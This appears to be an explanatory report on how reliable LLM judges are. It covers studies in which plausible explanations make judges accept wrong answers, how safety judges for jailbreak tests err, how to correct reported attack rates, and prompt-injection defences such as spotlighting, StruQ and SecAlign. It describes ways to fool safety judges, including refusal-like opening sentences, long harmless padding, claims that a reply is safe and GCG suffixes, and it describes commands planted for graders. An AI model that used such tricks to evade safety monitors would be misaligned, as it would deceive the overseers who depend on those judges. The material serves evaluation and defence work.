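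Training a model to reason is also different from asking a standard model to explain itself. The reasoning model o1 accepted 6.0% of the nearly empty answers, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o. But when Zhao and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B reason before each of five votes, its average acceptance rate rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. An operator who adds a request for reasoning to an existing grader should therefore test the new prompt as carefully as a new model.

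The newest judges in these four studies date from August 2025, so the error rates may not apply to 2026 models. A more recent side experiment by Gros and Gleave found that existing attacks on GPT-5.4-mini worked less often at a higher reasoning setting, but it does not show how well new attacks would work.

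## Plausible explanations for wrong answers

The student who answered 1987 could also argue for that date. He might write that Ronald Reagan called for the Wall to come down in a speech at the Brandenburg Gate in June 1987, that protests in East Germany followed, and that the border opened later that year. The speech is real, the paragraph contains no instructions or endorsements, and the false part reads like the rest. The teacher's grader can still compare 1987 with the reference answer, but many judges have no reference and must work out whether the argument is sound.

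### The JUPE experiment

JUPE is an image benchmark that Cai and colleagues published in October 2026. The judge gets no reference answer and picks one of four labels, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". Either of the two "incorrect" labels counts as a rejection. The judge assesses each answer twice, once alone and once with an explanation of 80 to 100 words.

GPT-5.4 mini wrote the explanations in three ways. For a plain justification, it received the image, the question and the answer, and explained why that answer was correct. The chain-of-thought explanations are the reasoning it wrote when it first answered the question. For deliberate persuasion, it rewrote that reasoning with one of 41 techniques, from expert endorsement to threats.

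The 14 judges were eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters and six commercial models from Google and OpenAI. The table shows how many of the 96 wrong answers each of eight judges rejected, and the average for all 14.

| Judge | No explanation | Plain justification | Chain of thought | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5% | 67.7% | 63.5% | 64.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.6% | 33.0% | 30.2% | 30.9% |
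| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 27.1% | 27.1% | 28.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.1% | 38.5% | 34.4% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17.7% | 13.5% | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 43.8% | 26.0% | 18.8% | 21.3% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 40.6% | 30.2% | 32.3% | 31.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 41.7% | 10.4% | 12.5% | 12.7% |
| Average of all 14 | 42.4% | 29.7% | 28.6% | 29.9% |

On average, the rejection rate for wrong answers fell by 12.7 percentage points with plain justifications, 13.8 with chains of thought and 12.5 with persuasion. For the open judges, it fell by about 20 points in all three cases. It fell by 4 to 13 points for four of the six commercial judges and rose for the other two.

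The judges accepted 58% of the wrong answers even when no explanation came with them. The questions were hard for the judges, which answered only 52% correctly on their own. GPT-5.4 mini had the lowest rejection rate, perhaps because it had written the wrong answers itself. Cai and colleagues ran the commercial judges at their lowest reasoning settings, so some of them may do better in normal use.

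Plausible explanations also reversed some confident verdicts. A judge accepted 36 to 39% of the wrong answers it had labelled "definitely incorrect" once they came with an explanation.

Adding persuasive language to the argument did not lower rejections any further. Three models rated how much rhetoric each technique contained, and the ratings did not correlate with the fall in rejections. Threats, rated highest, lowered rejections by 15.2 points, and a dense list of information, rated lowest, lowered them by 14.4. This is probably because every rewrite kept the original evidence, so the judge always saw much the same case for the answer. Some techniques backfired in the tests by Hwang and colleagues, where the added text was little more than the appeal itself.

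### Working out the change in threshold

The explanations made judges more likely to accept right answers too, which suggests a lower threshold (c). The calculation below uses the average rates for plain justifications.

| | No explanation | Plain justification |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected (CRR) | 42.4% | 29.7% |
| Right answers rejected (IRR) | 23.3% | 12.6% |
| z(CRR) | −0.192 | −0.533 |
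| z(IRR) | −0.729 | −1.146 |
| Discriminability (d') | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Decision criterion (c) | −0.46 | −0.84 |

The judges were already lenient, and the explanations made them much more so but barely changed d'. Chains of thought and persuasion gave almost the same result, with d' at about 0.62 for both and c at −0.88 and −0.84 respectively.

These values are approximate because they come from rates averaged over 14 judges, and z is a nonlinear function. Cai and colleagues instead calculated c and d' for each judge and then averaged the changes. They found that c fell by 0.39 with plain justifications, 0.45 with chains of thought and 0.39 with persuasion, and d' rose by 0.04 to 0.09.

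The evidence that the threshold fell is stronger than the evidence that d' stayed the same. For plain justifications, the 95% interval for the change in c runs from −0.50 to −0.29, well below zero. The interval for the change in d' runs from −0.16 to +0.26, which is wide given that d' was only about 0.5 initially. The judges could have lost a good part of their ability to tell the answers apart, or gained some, without the test detecting it.

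A d' of 0.54 is also low. With a neutral threshold (c = 0), a judge with this d' would reject 61% of wrong answers and 39% of right ones, so undoing the shift would still leave a weak judge. However, the average covers very different models. Calculated from each model's own rates without an explanation, d' is about 1.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.16 for Qwen3-VL-2B.

### Empty and mismatched explanations

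The effect depends on what the explanation contains. The judges rejected slightly more wrong answers when the explanation contained nothing about the picture than when there was no explanation (45.5% against 42.4%).

Mismatched explanations, which belong to a different question, had a far larger effect in the same direction. With them, the judges rejected 74.5% of the wrong answers, but also 54.0% of the right ones, up from 23.3%. The judges' task was only to decide whether the answer was correct, but the quality of the explanation evidently counted for or against the answer.

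The empty text is an imperfect control. It ends with a statement of only moderate confidence, and human raters found it harder to read than the plausible explanations (3.2 out of 5 against about 4.8). Hedging and clumsy prose may have made it less convincing to some judges, so the lack of specific support may not explain the whole difference.

The controls also help explain why the two judges resisted. Gemini 3.1 Pro became slightly stricter by the same amount whether the explanation was plausible or empty, so the argument itself had no visible effect. GPT-5.6 Luna's d' rose by 0.22 to 0.50 with plausible explanations, but also by 0.29 with the empty one. Reading any explanation seems to have helped Luna, which had previously done little better than chance.

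Luna's resistance did not carry over to a second dataset, which had 120 questions about objects in everyday scenes and explanations written by Grok 4.6. Across the 12 judges tested there, plain justifications lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers from 73.0% to 57.5%. When the team also drew a red box around the object the wrong answer named, the rate fell to 50.3%. The box only marked where that object was, so it gave the judge no evidence for the answer.

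In another variation, Cai and colleagues merged the answer and the explanation into a single response, as a student or chatbot normally would. The explanation then raised the average rating of wrong answers by 20 to 23% of the scale, compared with about 14% in the main test. The main results may therefore understate the problem for judges of free-form answers.

### Questions the judges could answer

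The judges accepted an average of about 16% of the deliberately wrong answers to the 70 easy questions when no explanation was given, even though they could answer nearly all of these questions themselves. Adding persuasive explanations raised the average to about 23%, and 11 of the 14 judges did worse. Cai and colleagues did not test plain justifications on this set.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered every question correctly but rejected only 86.4% of the wrong answers, and about 80% when they came with explanations. Gemma 3-4B, a small open model, answered 92.4% correctly, and explanations lowered its rejection rate from 73.8% to about 57%. The average drop was roughly half as large as on the harder questions, so knowledge probably gives some protection. But a judge that can answer a question correctly may still fail to use that knowledge when it reads someone else's answer.

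### One-sentence remedies

Cai and colleagues tested five one-sentence additions to the prompt on ten of the judges, with persuasive explanations attached to the answers. The two most effective were telling the judge to be conservative about accepting the answer, which raised rejections of wrong answers by 25%, and telling it to find its own answer first, which raised them by 13%. These are relative gains. If they applied to the average rejection rate of about 30% for all 14 judges, they would raise it to about 37% and 34%, still below the 42% rate without explanations.

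The effect also varied between judges. The conservative instruction raised Gemma 3-12B's rejection rate by 22.7 points, above its level without explanations, but lowered InternVL3.5-8B's by 1 point. Of the other three additions, one warned the judge that the explanation might bias it, one warned that the explanation might be persuasive, and one asked the judge to summarize the explanation first.

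Cai and colleagues report that explanations alone led the 14 judges to accept about 14% more right answers than they had with no explanation. With the two better remedies, the increase was 11 to 12%, so the remedies may have made judges reject a few right answers they would otherwise have accepted.

The test of having judges answer the question first was weak because they had hardly any room to work out an answer before choosing a label. The prompt still limited their output to a single letter, and most of them ran with little or no hidden reasoning. A fairer test would collect the judge's own answer in a separate call, before it sees the candidate answer. In a small test by Zheng and colleagues, solving the problem first more than halved GPT-4's errors.

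### Reasoning chains in text-only judging

Tu, Ni and Bi ran a similar comparison without images in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (April 2026). A model answered 500 questions from each of several datasets and wrote out its reasoning. Ten judges assessed the answers, first without the reasoning and then with it. They replied "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, so a rejection here may only mean that the judge didn't know.

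The table shows what share of wrong answers two of the judges accepted on factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset. These rates are converted from the paper's figures, which give the errors as a share of all answers.

| Who wrote the answer and reasoning | GPT-4o, answer alone | GPT-4o, with reasoning | Qwen3-8B, answer alone | Qwen3-8B, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 30% | 29% | 50% | 86% |
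| Qwen3-14B | 29% | 37% | 51% | 88% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32% | 38% | 57% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 17% | 87% | 23% | 91% |

Qwen3-8B, a weaker judge, accepted nearly everything once it saw reasoning, regardless of which model wrote it. GPT-4o was hardly affected by reasoning from Qwen3-8B but accepted 87% of DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers when they came with reasoning. On the same answers, reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance rate from 12% to 63%. A judge can therefore look safe when tested with a small model's explanations but still be fooled by a stronger model's. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's reasoning is better organised and more plausible, though they did not test this directly.

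They also tested reasoning that reads badly, by inserting four true but irrelevant sentences, about topics such as the Earth's orbit and the boiling point of water, at the start of Qwen3-8B's reasoning. GPT-4o's acceptance rate for all answers, right and wrong, fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's fell from 24.4% to 1.0%, although 44.8% of the answers were right. The same sentences usually had a smaller effect at the end. As with JUPE's mismatched explanations, judges rejected right answers because of faults in the accompanying text.

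### The case for showing the reasoning

A sensible argument for showing a judge the model's reasoning as well as its answer is that the reasoning can reveal grounds for doubting a wrong answer. For example, Qwen3-8B gave 1958 as the year Toyota came to the United States, but its reasoning included the caveat that some sources might give 1957, the dataset's answer, for the first import.

Tu and colleagues found some support for this among stronger judges. On the factual questions that Qwen3-8B answered, reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3.1's share of correct verdicts from 63.4% to 76.2%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 75.8% to 84.0%. Tu and colleagues take this as a sign that strong judges can use reasoning as evidence.

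With the reasoning, both judges became stricter but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted 23% of the wrong answers instead of 45%, but it also rejected 25% of the right ones instead of 9%. Its d' fell from 1.49 to 1.40, while its c rose from −0.62 to 0.03. Claude's d' fell from 1.88 to 1.59. The added strictness still improved the overall results because 77% of the answers were wrong.

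The reverse happened on GSM8K, where 94% of Qwen3-8B's answers were right. Qwen3-8B's accuracy as a judge rose from 75.2% to 94.6% when it was given the reasoning, because it then accepted 99% of the answers. Neither result shows that a judge used the reasoning to find errors. Showing this would require a higher d', or a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

Tu and colleagues ran one such test, on 70 right and 70 wrong answers to harder mathematics problems. Adding reasoning to the answers lowered GPT-4o's share of correct verdicts from 95.7% to 90.0% and Qwen3-14B's from 80.0% to 56.4%. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's from 52.9% to 63.6%, so reasoning sometimes helps, and not only for judges the paper classes as strong. The judges could not write out their own working before giving a verdict, which they may need to do to check somebody else's.

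### Asking about the outcome

Sometimes a judge must evaluate the explanation itself. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) studied explanations of why a rule-based system had turned down a request. In one example, a family applying for public housing has assets above the limit and already owns a home. Either fact alone disqualifies it. Gemma-4-12B's explanation mentions only the assets. The explanation is true, but if the family reduces its assets and applies again, it will be refused again because it still owns a home.

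A program that applies the rules exactly can tell whether acting on an explanation could change the decision. Arunkumar V compared the program's results with ratings from three LLM judges, each of which assessed 2,800 explanations by 20 models. The judges rated whether the stated reasons were true, and gave 84 to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. These ratings barely distinguished explanations that cited a real reason from those that didn't, although most of the high ratings were deserved because most explanations did cite one.

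The judges did much better when asked whether changing the stated facts would get the request approved. Their scores are AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen useful explanation above a useless one, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-6 Luna scored 97% on this question, Gemma-4-31B 92% and Qwen3.8-27B only 67%. The same judges scored 56 to 62% on the question about true reasons.

Nobody in this study was trying to fool the judges, and a true but incomplete explanation is a different fault from an argument for a false answer. The result still suggests asking the judge about consequences, because it then has to apply the rules to the case. If the judge is asked whether the reasons are correct, a plausible text can be enough to pass. Given the weak result for Qwen3.8-27B, an operator would have to check the judge against known outcomes before relying on it.

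### How people respond to the same kinds of text

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave people much the same job. High-school graduates judged DeepSeek-R1's answers to hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems that most of them couldn't solve. Each person saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct verdict. Each of the five groups had 25 people.

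| What people saw with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.2% | 60.4% |
| An argument for the answer | 58.0% | 74.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 54.0% | 75.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 51.0% | 66.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 46.9% | 67.7% |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that one-sided explanations and reasoning persuade people without informing them. An argument for the answer raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points and of wrong ones by 3.8, so people became somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The paper defines "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and this was highest (47.3%) when people saw no explanation.

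The 14 judges in JUPE showed no such benefit. Plain justifications raised their acceptance of right answers by 10.7 points and of wrong answers by 12.7. The comparison with people is rough, because the people judged different problems. Each group also gave only about 100 verdicts on wrong answers, so differences of a few points between the groups could easily be due to chance.

People were also poor at judging which text had helped them. They rated the one-sided argument helpful in 83% of cases, more often than any other kind of text, yet they accepted wrong answers most often when they saw it. Presenting arguments both for and against the answer was the only addition that lowered acceptance of wrong answers by more than a few points while raising acceptance of right ones. None of the five remedies tested on JUPE gave the judge an argument against the answer, so it is unclear whether presenting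 both sides would help a model.

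## Judges that score safety tests

Unlike most of the tests described so far, jailbreak tests use candidates without a known verdict. A researcher sends a chatbot several hundred disguised harmful requests, an LLM judge labels each reply harmful or harmless, and the attack success rate is the share of replies it labels harmful.

The judge's errors mislabel individual replies and together distort the success rate that people use to compare attacks, defences and chatbots. Flagging harmless replies makes a weak attack look strong, while missing harmful ones makes a weak safeguard look strong.

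Three rates describe these errors. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are harmful, recall is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless replies that it flags.

### Four judges and one set of replies

In June 2026, Gao compared four judges on 596 replies from the validation set of HarmBench, a public jailbreak benchmark. People had labelled every reply, and Gao treated their majority vote as the correct label. One judge was a classifier trained to detect harmful replies, and the other three were general chat models with a grading prompt.

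The classifier had a recall of 0.974 and a precision of 0.835, so it found nearly every harmful reply, but about one in six of its flags was a false alarm. The prompted judges made fewer false alarms but missed far more harmful replies, with precision between 0.81 and 0.94 and recall between 0.06 and 0.65.

Human annotators labeled 45% of the replies harmful. Gao's figures imply that the classifier would have labeled 53% harmful and the three prompted judges 36%, 8% and 3%, so the same chatbot could look very unsafe or almost perfectly safe depending on the judge.

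The prompted judges were small models running at reduced numerical precision, and Gao did not tune their prompts. Larger models with better prompts might miss much less.

### Framing, style and padding

Gao then took harmful replies that the judges had caught and added innocuous framing around them, without changing the harmful text. This changed the verdict to "harmless" in 57 to 100% of cases for the prompted judges and in at most 6.7% for the classifier. Adding just one opening sentence that sounded like a refusal changed 39 to 88% of the prompted judges' verdicts. Two people checked 80 of the altered replies that had fooled a judge, and all 80 still contained the harmful content. Two of the prompted judges had caught only 16 and 47 harmful replies, so their percentages are rough estimates.

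The classifier was much weaker against an attacker who had its weights. Gao used the weights to run GCG, a search that repeatedly swaps tokens in a piece of added text to push the model towards a chosen output. A short search flipped the classifier's verdict on 21 of 30 harmful replies that it had confidently flagged (70%, with a 95% interval of 54 to 86%).

Style can have a similar effect even when nobody is trying to fool the judge. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 replies, half of them harmful, as bullet points, as news and as stories. People who labelled the new versions without seeing the original labels gave the same label at least 99% of the time. The table shows the share of harmful replies that four trained safety judges missed.

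| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |

Each reply counts for two percentage points here, so only the larger changes mean much. Many jailbreaks ask for fiction or role-play, so a judge that overlooks harm in stories will make those jailbreaks look less effective than they are.

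Eiras and colleagues also added harmless text before and after each reply. WildGuard, the most accurate of the four judges on unaltered replies, then missed every harmful reply. ShieldGemma missed 90%, Llama Guard 28% and the HarmBench classifier 12%. But the HarmBench classifier missed 94% when the team attached a much longer harmless passage of at least 8,000 characters.

A fifth judge, Selene Mini, is a general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters. Text claiming that the reply was safe cut its accuracy from 89% to 10%. The judge missed 90% of the harmful replies but also flagged 90% of the harmless ones, so the text seems to have reversed its verdicts rather than made it lenient.

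To use these attacks, someone has to get the extra text into the chatbot's reply. Eiras and colleagues suggest that a developer could train a model to add it, or a user could write a jailbreak that makes the chatbot produce it along with the harmful answer. They did not test either method.

### Trained classifiers and prompted judges

Gao's results favour trained classifiers, but WildGuard's collapse shows that training alone doesn't make a judge robust. Classifiers can also raise too many false alarms. *JailbreakBench* (2024), another public benchmark, found that the HarmBench classifier wrongly flagged 26.8% of harmless replies in its test set. The benchmark uses a prompted Llama 3 70B instead, though the paper acknowledges that this might understate the success of attacks.

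How a prompted judge reaches its verdict makes a large difference. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared the HarmBench classifier with five prompted methods on two sets of human-labelled replies. All five prompted methods ran on the same model, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen modified so that it wouldn't refuse to read harmful text.

The best method, JADES, splits the harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the reply answers each one. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second. StrongREJECT came second, agreeing with the human labels on 89.5% and 93.0%. It first checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the reply is. The HarmBench classifier came third on both sets, with 88.3% on the first. Methods that ask for a single overall verdict did worse. On the second set, the JailbreakBench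 prompt was right 85.5% of the time, but its precision was 64.7%, so more than a third of the successes it reported were false positives.

Mu took the first set from the paper that introduced JADES, which may have given JADES an advantage there, but JADES also won on the second set. The study did not test replies altered to fool the judge, so it supports structured prompts for ordinary marking but does not show that they would withstand the framing that fooled Gao's prompted judges.

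Newer safety judges still disagree. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks spread over several messages, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B and gpt-oss-safeguard-20B scored the same attacks on two chatbots, and the resulting success rates differed by about 30%.

Some disagreement comes from different ideas of harm, and rewriting the definition in the prompt may not resolve it. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 general and safety-specific judges and found that they seldom changed a verdict when the definition they were given differed from their built-in one.

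### Model, attack and ambiguity

Developers usually check a judge on one collection of replies, and researchers then use it on others. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which appeared at ICML 2026, examines three ways in which the new replies can differ:

- **Victim model:** chatbots write differently, and a judge checked on one may misread another.
- **Attack:** some jailbreaks produce garbled or unusual text, unlike the harmful replies that the judge learned to recognise.
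- **Ambiguity:** subtle propaganda is harder to identify than explicit violence. The paper calls this data shift.

The team ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 requests from HarmBench, and collected 6,642 human labels. Labellers scored each reply from 1 to 5, and replies that scored 3 (partial compliance) or more counted as harmful.

To save effort, people labelled only replies that a trained version of StrongREJECT had flagged. They found 1,437 of these harmful, or 22%, so 78% of the flags were false alarms (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless). One of the attacks, Best-of-N, can try up to 10,000 variations of a single request, which creates many chances for a false alarm.

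The team then tested four other judges on a balanced sample of 2,746 replies, where guessing would be right half the time. Many of the results were close to 50%. On replies to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy ranged from 45% for Llama 3.1 8B to 58% for the larger Gemma model. Changing the threshold would not have helped much. JailJudge, another of the four, had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64 on Llama's replies, depending on the attack, where 0.5 is chance.

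These figures don't mean that safety judges guess at random in ordinary use. The first judge had already removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to mark, leaving replies that were either harmful or misleading enough for it to misjudge. The labellers also counted a reply as harmful if the chatbot tried to comply, even if its instructions would not work. A judge that looks for usable instructions would disagree with them because it defines harm differently.

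Keeping only the 41 requests that were easiest to judge raised average accuracy to 70%. The team released these requests as a benchmark, ReliableBench. It should give steadier results, but it leaves out the harms that judges find hardest to recognise, so a chatbot could fail badly on those without lowering its score.

Judge errors can also change how attacks rank. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after the team multiplied each rate by the judge's precision. Nobody labelled the replies that the judge marked safe, so its recall is unknown and the corrected rates may be too low.

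### Correcting a reported rate

If precision and recall are known, correcting a success rate takes one line of algebra. Let p be the observed rate, the share of replies that the judge flags, and let θ be the true share that are harmful. The replies that are both harmful and flagged make up p × precision of the total. They also make up θ × recall. Setting these equal gives:

θ = p × precision / recall

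Gao's classifier has a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974, so an observed rate of 60% becomes 0.60 × 0.835 / 0.974, or about 51%. Multiplying by precision removes the false alarms, and dividing by recall adds back the successes the judge missed. Gao's correction, described earlier, leaves out recall. That makes little difference for a classifier that misses under 3% of harmful replies, but for a judge with a recall of 0.65, the estimate would be about a third too low.

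This formula has a serious weakness, because precision depends on the share of replies that are harmful. Gao's figures imply that the classifier flagged 52 of 326 harmless replies, a false-positive rate of about 16%. The table applies that rate and the same recall to two hypothetical sets of 1,000 replies.

| | 450 harmful replies | 50 harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies flagged | 438 | 49 |
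| Harmless replies flagged | 88 | 152 |
| Observed rate | 52.6% | 20.1% |
| Actual precision | 83% | 24% |
| True rate | 45% | 5% |
| Estimate using Gao's precision of 0.835 | 45% | 17% |

The judge is equally good in both columns, but in the second it has far more harmless replies to misjudge and far fewer harmful ones to find, so most of its flags are wrong. A precision of 0.835, measured where almost half the replies were harmful, overstates the precision in the second column more than threefold. Researchers overstate precision in the same way whenever they measure it on a successful attack and apply it to a weak one or to a well-defended chatbot.

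Recall and the false-positive rate don't depend on this mix, because each describes only harmful or only harmless replies. The observed rate is the sum of the correct flags and the false ones:

p = recall × θ + false-positive rate × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives:

θ = (p − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this estimator in 1978, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes. With Gao's classifier, it corrects an observed rate of 60% to 54% and an observed rate of 20% to 5%.

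The second estimate is fragile because 20% is close to the false-positive rate. With 326 harmless replies, the 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate runs from about 12 to 20%. That uncertainty alone would put the true rate between roughly 0 and 9%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore recommends reporting a confidence interval with the corrected figure.

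*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the estimate also becomes unstable when recall is barely higher than the false-positive rate. Gao's weakest judge had a recall of 0.06, so a one-percentage-point change in the observed rate would move the estimate by at least 16 points. If such a judge reports no successful attacks, we still know almost nothing about how many there were.

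### Error rates from the wrong sample

The second formula still assumes that the judge errs as often on the new replies as on the labelled ones, which may not hold when the chatbot or attack changes. For example, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from the industry group MLCommons, used a set of LLM judges to score eight open models. On 859 labelled replies, the judges missed 16.4% of the harmful ones and flagged 37.9% of the harmless ones. In the benchmark, they flagged 11.08% of replies to plain requests and 18.65% of replies to jailbreaks. With the same error rates, they would have flagged at least 37.9% of each.

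These numbers can't all describe the same kind of replies. Judges that flag 37.9% of harmless replies would flag at least that share of the benchmark, even if every reply in it were harmless. For the jailbreak results, the formula gives (0.1865 − 0.379) / (0.836 − 0.379), or −42%. The labelled replies were probably harder to judge than typical benchmark replies, which may often be plain refusals.

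Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise and rely on comparisons between models instead. Comparing models cancels errors that affect them all equally, but Maple and colleagues acknowledge that the judges' errors may vary between models and attacks.

Correcting for a judge's errors can also raise a reported rate. The research organisation FAR.AI scores jailbreaks of commercial chatbots with three graders running on GPT-5.4-mini, and counts a success only if all three agree. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) checked this system against 600 human labels. The system flagged 2.3% of the harmless replies but missed 23.6% of the harmful ones. Correcting for those error rates would raise an observed success rate of 60% to about 78%.

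A single correction would not suit every subject, however, because the system missed 33% of successful jailbreaks in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity. The true miss rate could also be higher than 23.6% because of how the team chose replies for labelling. It balanced 400 of the 600 between replies the system had flagged and replies it had passed. If flagged replies are rarer than that in actual testing, the sample contains too few passed replies, which are the ones that could include missed jailbreaks. Weighting each group by its actual frequency would fix this.

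Given these uncertainties, it makes sense to publish the observed rate as well as the corrected one. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of their assignment, gives the observed rate as its main result and uses the corrected one to show how much judge error could affect that result. Readers can redo the correction if a paper also publishes the judge's recall and false-positive rate for each chatbot and attack, along with the number of labels used to estimate them.

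## Isolating untrusted text in the prompt

Operators often try changing the prompt first because this needs no new model and adds almost nothing to the running cost. Prompt isolation means marking off the candidate, or moving it to another part of the prompt, so that the judge treats it as data to assess rather than instructions to follow. The history teacher can do this in several ways with the answer from the student who wrote 1987 and added a command to the grader.

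### Delimiters, repeated instructions and warnings

The simplest way to isolate a student's answer is to put a delimiter, such as a pair of angle brackets, before and after it. The prompt tells the model that everything between the marks comes from a student, and that it must not obey any instructions there. But the student can type the closing mark himself, and anything he writes after it will seem to be the teacher's words. The software can prevent this by deleting the marks from each answer before building the prompt.

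Sandwiching repeats the teacher's instructions after the answer, so a command from the student is no longer the last instruction the model reads before its verdict. The teacher can also warn the model that the answer may contain attempts at manipulation and tell it only to assess the answer.

Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, tested some of these methods on 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing a command to drop the task and reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023 version) summarised the documents without a defence, about 60% of the attacks succeeded. A warning alone made almost no difference, but a warning with delimiters halved the rate. Hines and colleagues still advise against delimiters because an attacker who learns the system prompt can easily imitate them, and because better methods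 are available.

### Marking or encoding every word

Hines and colleagues call a family of methods that show the model where a text came from "spotlighting". Delimiters are the weakest of the three they tested. The second, datamarking, replaces every space in the untrusted text with an unusual character, so the student's answer reaches the model as "The^Wall^came^down^in^1987". The prompt explains the marking and tells the model to take no instructions from marked text. The student can't escape by typing a closing mark, because the software marks every word he adds. Hines and colleagues suggest using a private-use Unicode character, which the software can safely delete from incoming text before marking it.

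The third method encodes the whole text. In ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, the answer becomes "Gur Jnyy pnzr qbja va 1987". The model has to decode the text as it works, and an injected command no longer looks like an ordinary instruction.

Both methods did much better than delimiters. With datamarking, attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded 3.1% of the time in summarising and 8.0% in answering questions about a document. Attacks on GPT-4 succeeded 1.0% of the time in answering questions. Encoding reduced the attack success rates for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.0% and 1.8%. Datamarking did not reduce GPT-3.5 Turbo's performance on four standard language benchmarks, but encoding reduced it severely because the model made decoding mistakes. GPT-4 handled encoded text well.

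These results come from 2023 models and variations on one simple attack, written without knowledge of the defence. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports a later test at Google that also casts doubt on the explanation for why marking works. The researchers inserted a marker into emails at every eighth character and found that this worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the injected command, which made the model less likely to recognise it as a command. If so, the markers protect the model by garbling the attack and do little to help it tell whose text it is reading. The researchers expected the method to work poorly against attacks in some languages.

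Hines and colleagues tested summarising and question answering, but judging has extra requirements. Datamarking replaces spaces, which would interfere with assessing a program's layout, and they note that it may not suit code. With encoding, a judge that misreads one digit while decoding could fail a correct answer.

### Training a model to ignore instructions in data

In a prompt, a developer can only tell a model to keep data apart from instructions, whereas further training can change how readily it does so. *StruQ* (2024) combines training with a fixed prompt format. Software places the instructions and the data in separate sections, marks them with reserved tokens, and deletes any copies of those tokens from the data. The model is then trained on examples in this format, some with an injected instruction in the data, so that it learns to follow only the instruction section.

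*SecAlign* (2024) uses a similar format but trains the model on pairs of responses. A program adds an unrelated instruction to the data in an ordinary training example. In one example, the real instruction is to write a Python function, the data specifies that the function should test whether a number is prime, and the added instruction is to answer whether dinosaurs existed. The preferred response contains the function, and the rejected one answers the question about dinosaurs. Training makes preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. Nobody has to label the pairs, because the added instruction is already known.

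In about 90% of the examples, the program adds the instruction without disguising it. The other 10% use fake completion, which makes the original task look finished.

*May I have your Attention?* (2025) reports that both systems reduced the success of hand-written attacks to nearly zero, and that SecAlign did the same for attacks generated by GCG, the token-swapping search. It then presents attacks designed around the model's architecture that break defences of this type.

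Most operators of LLM judges can't use either method directly. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (Alam, Islam and colleagues, 2026) points out that StruQ requires a modified interface and a retrained model, which is difficult when the model is available only as an online service.

### Four defences on translation judges

Li and colleagues used RobustJudge to test eight defences, all on machine translation. Four separate the candidate from the instructions, and the other four look for suspicious candidates or break up their text. The table shows averages over six translation directions. "Ordinary scoring kept" is the benign utility defined earlier.

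| Defence | ASR without it | ASR with it | Change in points | Ordinary scoring kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delimiters | 59.7% | 61.1% | +1.37 | 93.4% |
| Sandwiching | 59.7% | 63.8% | +4.08 | 92.2% |
| Extra instructions | 59.7% | 61.8% | +2.06 | 93.0% |
| Adapted StruQ | 66.3% | 59.8% | −6.49 | 84.1% |

Li and colleagues report limited gains in robustness from the first three defences, but in their figures attacks succeeded slightly more often with each of them. The increases for delimiters and extra instructions are smaller than the variation between translation directions, so those two defences may have had no effect on attacks. They still changed the judges' ordinary scores by about 7%.

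Of the four defenses, only the adapted StruQ lowered the attack success rate. But its baseline rate was 6.6 points higher than that of the other three, so after the reduction, attacks still succeeded about as often as they did against the undefended judges used as the baseline for the other three. The reduction also varied widely between translation directions, with a standard deviation of 8.67 points.

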